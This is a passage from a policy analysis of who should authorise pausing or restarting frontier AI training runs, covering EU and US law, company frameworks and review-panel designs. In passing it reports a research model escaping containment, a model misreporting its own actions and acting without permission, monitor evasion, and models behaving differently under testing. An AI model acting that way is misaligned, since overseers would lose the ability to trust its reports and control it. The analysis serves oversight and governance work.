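*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, and the Commission has warned companies that haven't signed the Code to expect more requests for information.

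### What the EU's AI Office can do if it disagrees

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The Office can now demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

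The strongest of these measures concern the market, and a recall has no effect on a model that its developer has never released. The Office could plausibly demand better safeguards for a model still in training, and the threat of a fine would make the demand hard to ignore. But neither Christoph nor the European Commission lists an order to stop training among the Office's powers.

The Office may achieve more by negotiating. The Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". If a company offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. For example, OpenAI could promise not to resume a certain kind of training run without specified safeguards, and breaking that promise would have legal consequences once the Commission had made it binding. The Office would then have some influence over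 development without a general power to forbid it, but only if the company offered a commitment.

### The United States: voluntary tests and one abrupt order

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law designed to let officials stop the development of a dangerous model, and the government relied mainly on cooperation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an executive order that called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber abilities before release.

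A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" in August that it planned to delay Astra's release. Officials had briefed selected companies that week on a process for reviewing models but left open how long a review would take and who would have access to the models. Both the process and OpenAI's notice concerned release, and knowing about the delay gave the administration no formal part in deciding when training could resume. The voluntary White House Accord that followed in September added promises about internal controls and auditors.

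The administration had already used compulsion once. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, but the order was closer to a prohibition, because Anthropic had already released the model. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government gave Anthropic no due process and used powers not designed for advanced AI.

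### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

One federal bill would let an official stop development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had first circulated a broad draft called the Great American AI Act, which relied on licensed auditors. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written because it displaced too much state law. He also thought the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate.

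The FRONTIER Act, a narrower successor to earlier proposals, adds an emergency power. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, describes it as still mainly about visibility, but with "a big stick attached".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

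An order would work like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days.
3. The company can request a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
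5. The company can challenge the order in federal court, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets the conditions or the danger has passed.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and wilful violations would be crimes. The power would also be the only one federal officials could use to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which should prevent them from improvising another order like June's on those grounds.

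The secretary could limit an order to part of the work, or make it depend on particular safeguards. An official could therefore have ordered something close to the partial pause that OpenAI chose in August, when safety research continued while the largest run was on hold.

But the word "imminent" makes the power much better suited to stopping a run after a warning than to deciding whether a run may restart. When OpenAI restarted its largest run, it had installed new controls and Astra had not caused a public incident, so a secretary who only doubted that the controls were good enough would have struggled to meet the test of imminence. The escape of a research model on 20 September would have made a stronger case for using the power.

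The bill sets a lower standard for outside reviewers, which it calls independent verification organisations. They would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A reviewer would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding that a model failed this test and posed an imminent danger. The emergency power would not apply to a model that failed the test but posed no imminent danger.

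Some dangerous models could also fall outside the bill. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, companies may need less computing power to train equally capable models.

### Anthropic's changing position

In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation of AI like that for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal Anthropic published the same day would have required independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The proposal dealt mainly with the release of models, and would also have let the government block or delay dangerous deployments.

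A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked that autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The critic Nathan Calvin said it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block development or deployment, while overriding significant parts of state law. If so, officials could in principle have stopped a training run but would rarely have managed to. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better but disagreed with Calvin's broader criticism of the company.

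On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control of the overall pace of progress. The passages on who decides appear in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. The government could then block both releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a well-defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

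Under this proposal a company would still make the first decision, but the government could overrule it. "Unacceptable" risk is a broader ground than "imminent" risk, so officials could act before an emergency. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Amodei also wrote that the government should block new models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a rule could work much like a licence if companies had to prove the improvements before going further. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on the same day that progress past successive thresholds should require showing that safeguards are sufficient. In the sentence Deutscher quotes, they don't specify who would judge whether a company had shown this.

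A sceptic could reply that executives risk little by endorsing a law that may never pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Still, Anthropic would now find it awkward to oppose a bill that let officials block training.

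The proposals compare as follows:

| Law or proposal | Could an official stop development? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power; the AI Office can require safeguards and restrict a model's sale | In force |
| Great American AI Act | No clear power | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee |
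| Anthropic's leaked draft | Apparently, but with a very high bar | Shared with Congress |
| Amodei's November principles | Yes, for an unacceptable risk | Outline only |

### Why an outside authority might decide better

An elected government has a better claim than a company's directors or engineers to decide how much risk the public should bear. It can also weigh a model's benefits without counting the company's profit among them.

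Laws also apply to companies that would never restrain themselves, whereas a board veto at Anthropic does not constrain its rivals. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about the dangers of superintelligence. If only the careful companies have strong internal checks, much of the public's risk depends on the least careful company.

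An authority that examines several companies can also notice problems that no single company would. If one model escaped through a gap in its developer's network filtering, officials could ask every other developer about the same gap before the next large training run.

Government testing could provide the evidence for these decisions, but only if it happens early enough and covers the right things. A test of cyber ability just before release comes too late to affect most of the training, and it doesn't show whether the company can contain the model. Amodei's proposals would partly address this by having auditors stage simulated cyberattacks to see how well a company protects its model weights, and by giving embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Longer access matters because officials who had a model like Astra for only a few days would probably be easier to fool than the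 people who trained it.

### Too few experts, too little time

Most people who understand these models well work for the companies that build them. Christoph says the EU unit that oversees the most advanced models is small and that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the unit to grow to 100 people. An understaffed regulator may approve or refuse models because it cannot understand them.

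Governments can hire such people. The same drafters pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. Bullock argues that expertise takes years to build, so the United States should start now, before it needs that expertise. This is a good argument for testing programmes and a regulator with a growing staff, but a weaker one for requiring a licence for every large training run next year.

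Delay is a related problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. A licence could cause the same delays as a board's prior approval, while a power to prohibit would let training continue as officials collected evidence. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are a sensible compromise because the secretary can act first and prove the case within weeks.

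Outside review also spreads secrets. To judge a training run, officials need to know how the company protects the model's weights and where that protection is weak, and a thief could use the same information. The public may learn little. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so a company could stop work for weeks without the public knowing why. Congress would still receive every order.

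### Officials who misuse the power, or never use it

The most serious objection is that a government that can halt a training run could use safety as an excuse to punish a company that criticises the president, or to help a favoured rival. Bullock notes that much of the online discussion after the June order against Anthropic turned to the administration's motives. Without a published finding or a hearing, outsiders had little chance of telling a security decision from a political one.

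The FRONTIER Act's time limits, written reasons and court review would make abuse harder. But the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision, and would have to consult the government's new AI security official but not get that official's agreement. The bill also excludes risks from the government's own lawful activities, so an agency's lawful use of a model could not be grounds for an order, even if that use was dangerous.

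A commerce secretary could also fail to stop work when a stop was justified. Bullock observed that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. If companies weakened their own checks because they expected the government to catch mistakes, an indifferent official could leave the public worse protected than before. An outside power to stop work is therefore safer as an addition to internal checks than as a replacement for them.

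### Moving the work abroad

Strict rules in one country could push training to another. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, because an order would bind a developer's affiliates and successors, so an American company could not escape one by handing the training run to a foreign subsidiary. An order would be much harder to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the United States. Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights.

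The EU's influence depends more on access to its market. A company that disliked the AI Office's demands could withhold a model from Europe and continue training it elsewhere, though it would lose its European customers. The threat to restrict sales is therefore stronger against a company that wants to sell a model soon than against one that plans to use it only internally.

### Binding review, with the company still deciding

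A middle option would make outside review compulsory but leave the decision to the company. The law could bar a company from starting a large training run, or resuming one after a serious incident, until a qualified reviewer had reported on the safeguards. The company would have to answer the report in writing and could then proceed even if the reviewer objected. OpenAI's leaders can currently decide without waiting for the company's own advisers, and Anthropic's outside reviews can arrive after the decision, so even a duty to wait would change practice at both companies.

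An outside reviewer who could report on the work but not stop it would avoid some of the problems with a government veto. A politician who wanted to attack a company could do less with such a reviewer, and the government would not need enough experts to judge every run itself. However, a determined chief executive could continue the work despite a damning report.

How well outside review works depends largely on who chooses and pays the reviewer. Under an Illinois law, AI companies pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects such a market to favour the auditors who cause their customers the least trouble. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act would require reviewers to show that they are independent of the industry. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the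 developer failed to make. This would give reviewers a strong reason to report problems in writing. However, the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent to lax reviews.

The bill requires continuous assessment of the largest developers but does not require a report before each major training run. Congress could add that requirement and keep the duty to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. A company could then overrule a reviewer who thought only that its safeguards were weak, but if the reviewer thought a catastrophe was close, the case would go to the secretary, who could stop the work.

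## Whether one body should approve both development and release

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the same executives decide whether to continue developing a critical-risk model and whether to release it. But the two decisions differ in ways that could justify assigning them to different people.

### How the two decisions differ

Development and release create different risks. During training, a model may act dangerously or someone may steal it, and release adds customers who may misuse it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as the models improve, so the difference is shrinking.

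The evidence for the two decisions also arrives at different times. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists claims that could show a model is safe enough. Three concern malicious users: that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, and that only trustworthy people have access. A company can't test these claims properly until the model is nearly finished. Another five concern a model causing harm on its own. One of them is that the model lacks the access it would need to do so. A company needs evidence for these five while training is under way.

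Some problems appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model trained for very long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed. The company paused their access and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions.

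Questions about development can come up on any day of a training run, but major development decisions may not come much more often than releases. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra and prepared to release another. In the same period it paused reinforcement learning, held back its largest run and later stopped training again, and each time it had to decide when to restart.

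A company can usually undo a release if the model runs on its own servers. It can also limit who gets the model first, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before its paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A mistaken decision to continue development is harder to undo, because the company can't delete stolen copies of the weights.

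Outsiders see far more of a release than of development. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Altman said the company made "many changes" after discussions with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). No comparable exchange is publicly known for OpenAI's decisions that summer to resume paused training. Outsiders may see more of development in future. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

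### The case for one body

Decisions about development and release depend on much of the same evidence about what the model can do, how it might cause severe harm and whether monitoring works. A body that has followed a model since the middle of training already knows which tests were weak and which problems the engineers never fully explained, while a separate release committee would have to learn this from a report.

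A single body also leaves no gap between the stages. A gap is most likely at internal use, because it resembles development in some ways and release in others. OpenAI's framework treats a system used only by staff as a deployment only if it is an agent that substantially advances what AI can do. With two bodies, each could reasonably assume that the other was responsible for a smaller internal launch.

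Having two bodies also lets managers choose the more lenient one. Suppose the development panel is known to be lenient. Managers who want thousands of employees to use a new model could call the launch a research experiment and take it to that panel. If one body approved both development and release, calling the launch an experiment wouldn't change who decides.

Two bodies could get the first of these benefits by sharing all their files. They could close the gap with a rule that assigns every kind of internal use to one of them. Stopping managers from choosing the more lenient body would be harder, because someone would have to interpret the rule, and managers usually write the first description of what they want to do.

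### The case for two bodies

People who let a project continue may find it hard to admit later that they were wrong. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students who had chosen a failing investment put more new money into it than students who had inherited someone else's choice. Staw and two colleagues later found a similar pattern at Californian banks, which were more likely to recognise bad loans after senior managers had left. Members of a safety panel don't have the same incentives as bankers, but a panel that approved a training run might still judge the resulting model too generously.

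Release committees also tend to meet too late to affect development. By then the company has trained the model, perhaps used it internally for weeks, and told customers to expect it. This is a good reason to review development earlier, but it doesn't show that the reviewers have to be different people, since a single body could start earlier and review both.

A more practical argument for separate bodies is that the two decisions require different expertise. A panel deciding whether a training run may continue needs people who understand training, network isolation and the protection of model weights, and who can meet at short notice. A release panel needs people who know how criminals misuse products and how customers behave. One committee could include all of them, but many would have little to contribute to any particular decision.

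A second review also gives the company another chance to catch a mistake. If each of two panels missed a serious flaw one time in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only one time in 25. In practice, the panels would read many of the same reports, so they would make some of the same mistakes. A flaw the second panel finds at release may also have already caused harm during training.

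### An invented example: a threshold crossed halfway through training

Suppose a company plans an eight-week training run. Halfway through, a scheduled test suggests that the model has crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The training machines have no internet connection, but the monitoring system covers only half of the jobs in which the model uses tools. The company hopes to release the model ten weeks later.

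| | One panel for both decisions | Separate development and release panels |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Engineers pause the unmonitored jobs. The panel confirms the pause and lets the monitored jobs continue. | Engineers do the same. The development panel confirms the pause, and the release panel has no role yet. |
| Day 14 | The monitor now covers every job, but it missed two of 50 simulated attacks. The panel allows a full restart because the machines are still isolated. | The development panel sees the same results and allows the restart for the same reason. |
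| Release | The panel remembers the two missed attacks and asks for new tests. It must also judge a model that it allowed the company to finish. | The release panel looks at the model afresh. It knows about the missed attacks only if someone gives it the file. |

Engineers and automatic systems have to protect people in the first hours of day 1 because neither panel can act fast enough. The choice between one panel and two therefore matters mainly on day 14 and at release.

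The monitor's two failures have different consequences on each of those dates. On day 14, a model that evades the monitor still has to get out of an isolated network. After release it can reach the internet, so the company relies more heavily on the monitor. A single panel could mistake its earlier approval for proof that the monitor is good enough for release. If the panel rejects the monitor at release, it will have to explain why it allowed training with that monitor in place, and its members may prefer to ask for a small improvement.

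With two panels, an internal launch could go ahead without approval from either. Around day 30, managers might want 2,000 employees to use the model for programming, with access to the internet and the company's code. This would remove the isolation that justified the restart, but the development panel would consider it a deployment, and the release panel would review only products for customers.

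The development panel could also fail to learn what the release panel finds. If the release panel finds that the monitor misses a whole class of attacks, it can refuse the release. But the company may be using the same monitor to train its next model. Unless the release panel is required to tell the development panel, that training could continue with a known weakness.

### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

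Medicine has divided similar decisions among separate bodies for decades. An ethics committee approves a drug trial before it starts. While a large trial runs, a data monitoring committee often reviews whether it should continue. A licensing authority, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, later decides whether the company may sell the drug.

A monitoring committee normally consists of doctors and at least one statistician who have no other part in the trial. It works as follows:

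1. Before the results come in, the committee agrees with the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, when it will review the data and what would justify stopping.
2. At each review, a statistician compares patients who received the drug with those who didn't. The sponsor's managers and the treating doctors usually don't see the comparison, so early trends can't influence them.
3. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.
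4. The sponsor decides, and tells the regulator and the ethics committees if it stops for safety reasons.

Reviewing a drug trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If the drug has no effect, a single review at the conventional 5% standard has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway, but five reviews have about a 14% chance. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence at the early reviews. An AI company that tests a model many times during training will also get more false alarms, although it may accept them if missing a real danger would be much worse.

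These committees have stopped valuable projects. On 2 December 2006, one recommended that Pfizer stop its trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, because 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer ended the trial that day, although it had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib and its chief executive had praised the drug to investors two days earlier.

A committee can also miss a danger or fail to act on it. In late 1999, the committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx learned that 79 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking another painkiller. The committee let the trial continue. It had some reason to, because the other painkiller might have been protecting the heart, but Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 over its risk to the heart. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair had owned Merck shares. A separate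 body therefore also needs to be financially independent.

The best argument for copying this arrangement is that the committee and the regulator strengthen each other. The committee can usually only advise, but a sponsor that ignores its advice must later seek approval from a regulator that can find out what the committee recommended. A development panel at an AI company would have more influence if a separate release body were sure to read its advice.

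The comparison has limits. The panel has much less to measure than a monitoring committee, which counts deaths in two similar groups of patients. A training run has no control group, and the disaster the panel is trying to prevent has never happened. Patients in a trial have also usually agreed to the risk, unlike the people an escaped model might harm.

Only the medical committee, not the sponsor, sees the comparison between the groups, whereas an AI company's staff see the results first and decide how to present them. When Pfizer stopped giving patients torcetrapib, the danger to them largely ended. But a company that stops a training run still has the dangerous weights, so the panel must also decide how to store them, who may use them and whether to delete them.

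### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gave up a product that was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help.

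Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it had also become more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI does not appear to have named the person who made it or said what its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate was responsible for the decision.

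OpenAI refused the release but did not end development. It said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. At the time, it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because of the escape on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞, it investigated the cause, added blocks in two independent layers, and ended the pause on 1 October. Within three days, OpenAI had refused to release one model and allowed training of its most capable models to resume.

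These decisions can be consistent. An isolated network can contain a model that acts without permission, but a customer who connects the same model to an email account doesn't have that protection. The dishonesty is harder to dismiss during development, because researchers also rely on a model's account of its own actions when they supervise it. If the methods used to train GPT-6.1 had made it less honest, whoever approved the October restart needed to know that.

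Jain seemed to recognise the connection. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quoted her as saying that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped a model to users. It is not publicly known whether anyone used the GPT-6.1 results to decide on the restart.

The withdrawal is also evidence against the claim that a late review can't stop a release, since the launch was only days or weeks away. It is weak evidence about whether two bodies would do better than one. OpenAI's leadership had authority over both decisions and still reached different answers.

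### Separate safeguards at three stages

Seven weeks later, in November 2026, OpenAI explained how its safeguards change over a model's life. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 summarised the stages in detail.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It places each job in a restricted environment, separates that environment from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

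OpenAI gave three reasons for these strict controls. Models in research haven't finished their safety training. Experiments can be larger than anything a customer would run. In one, 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually.

Internal use begins when staff take the model outside the isolated environment. It can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI called a major change in risk. Before this stage, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it. One test recreates past programming sessions to see how the model behaves. The company also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

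Before external release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. This shows how information from one stage can help with the next decision.

The arrangement is partway between having one approving body and having two. Each stage has its own review, but SAG may examine the decisions at any stage, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees all of them. This should make it easier to share evidence between stages, although SAG isn't required to take part.

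The reviews take place when a model moves from one stage to the next. A model that crosses a threshold halfway through training stays in the research stage, and so does a run that restarts after a pause. The November reviews might therefore not cover the decision on day 14 in the example. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases fill part of this gap.

### One committee with two voting rules

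A company could keep a single committee but require more agreement for some decisions than for others. For example, a committee of seven might need four votes to approve an ordinary release but five to restart a critical-risk training run.

Requiring five votes instead of four can make the committee much less likely to approve inadequate safeguards, but it also leads to more unnecessary refusals. Suppose each member independently has a 30% chance of judging the safeguards wrongly. If the safeguards are inadequate, the committee will approve them about 13% of the time under the four-vote rule and about 3% under the five-vote rule. If they are adequate, it will refuse about 13% of the time under the four-vote rule and about 35% under the five-vote rule.

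Real members influence one another and read the same reports, so the benefit would be smaller than in these figures. The higher bar still makes sense for a restart if wrongly continuing would do more harm than wrongly pausing. The same reasoning could justify requiring five votes to release model weights, because the company can never recall them.

Using different voting rules for different decisions lets one body keep all the evidence in one place. However, members may still be attached to their earlier approvals, and managers have a new reason to argue about how a decision is classified, because calling a restart a "continuation" might let them avoid a vote.

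### A second panel only for restarts

Another option is to have one body approve routine development and release, and to send a training run to a second panel only when the company wants to restart it after a safety pause. The people who approved the original safeguards would then not be the only ones judging whether the repairs were good enough.

The workload should be manageable, since OpenAI's major pauses in the summer of 2026 would have given such a panel a handful of cases. The panel could include two members of the main body, who know the model's history, and several security and training specialists who had no part in the original approval. The company would need to define a safety pause to include partial pauses, or managers could avoid the panel by keeping a small part of the run going.

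In the example, the restart panel would meet before day 14 and see that the monitor had missed two attacks. It could let the run resume on condition that the model stayed in isolation. If managers then wanted employees to use the model on day 30, they would have to return to the panel, because that use would end the isolation its approval depended on. The main body would receive the panel's findings before the release.

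In this design, the second panel can't catch a run that should have stopped but never did. If the company fails to notice on day 1 that the model has crossed the threshold, or explains away the result, there is no pause and so no restart to review. The main body would still need regular test results during training, even if no one had raised an alarm.

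## Whether safeguards can be judged by fixed rules

If a company has written in advance that a monitor must catch at least 49 of 50 simulated attacks before a training run can restart, the run stays on hold when the monitor misses two, no matter who is deciding. Without such a rule, a chief executive with customers waiting and a safety officer with a secure job could look at the same result and reach opposite decisions.

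The dispute over who should decide depends partly on how much discretion the standard leaves. A company that can fix the standard beforehand mainly needs people who will measure honestly, although someone still has to choose the tests. When the standard leaves room for discretion, the outcome depends heavily on the judge's incentives and expertise.

### What OpenAI's sufficiency test requires

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI prepares for that judgement with what looks quite like a fixed rule. It requires every safeguard to have a method of measuring how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", the result it must reach.

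The results go into the Safeguards Report, which should also note any limitations of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs the report alongside the model's capabilities and marginal risk, and can ask experts for advice. It recommends going ahead if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI gives no number for an acceptable residual risk and no method for combining the results for separate safeguards. Suppose a model evades its monitor in 4% of attempts and escapes its test environment in 1%. If the two failures are independent, both will happen in about one attempt out of 2,500. If the skill that lets the model evade the monitor also helps it escape, the rate could be close to one in 100. SAG has to judge which rate is closer to the truth, and whether either is low enough for a model that may make many attempts.

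OpenAI says its examples of safeguards for High models are not a definitive checklist, and it has published no standard for safeguards on Critical models. It also wants SAG's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable management, but it may favour continuing development when the case is doubtful.

There is a decent argument for leaving out a numerical limit. No AI model has killed thousands of people, so reviewers can't use past cases to calculate how likely that is. They would still have to estimate the risk by judgement, even if a limit of 0.5% made the decision look objective.

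### Judgement enters at the threshold

A fixed rule should be easier to set for the earlier question of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a company can at least test for that. Even so, OpenAI bases its finding on "holistic judgment" as well as the preset scores for its automated tests.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement shows why it is hard to rely on numbers alone. The more precise version is a fivefold speed-up in research that lasts several months, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator. By the time staff can measure it, the model has been speeding up research for months. The leading indicator, an agent that outperforms human research scientists, could give an earlier warning, but someone has to decide which scientists to compare it with and on what work.

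In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But the company wrote that confidently ruling out that ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic didn't rely on those assessments alone. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to set out the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is sensible when it's unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a mistaken finding matters less if the company has already done much of what crossing would require.

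### METR's criticism of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report, also from February, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models already scored so high on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one.

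The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey. The survey itself introduced some questions as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

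METR doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also recommended measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly the company's algorithms were becoming more efficient.

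METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A model still in training has no record of public use, so anyone deciding whether to continue its development would lack that evidence.

Testing may not fill the gap either. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

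METR also questioned whether full automation was the right threshold. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, so a model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold. By the autumn METR was worried about a different mismatch, in which models cross a threshold while the risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

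METR had extensive access to private data for the August edition, but it still needed to use judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

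### Safety cases and the burden of proof

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. For a training run, the setting includes the computers, the network and the staff on call, so a case that holds for one run may fail for another that uses the same model.

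The author starts with the claim that the run is safe enough and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover three areas, which 卜 describes in some detail. A case for a large reinforcement learning run might go like this:

- The training is unlikely to teach the model to misbehave. Staff and AI agents have reviewed the training data, repaired tasks that the model could cheat on, and tracked whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
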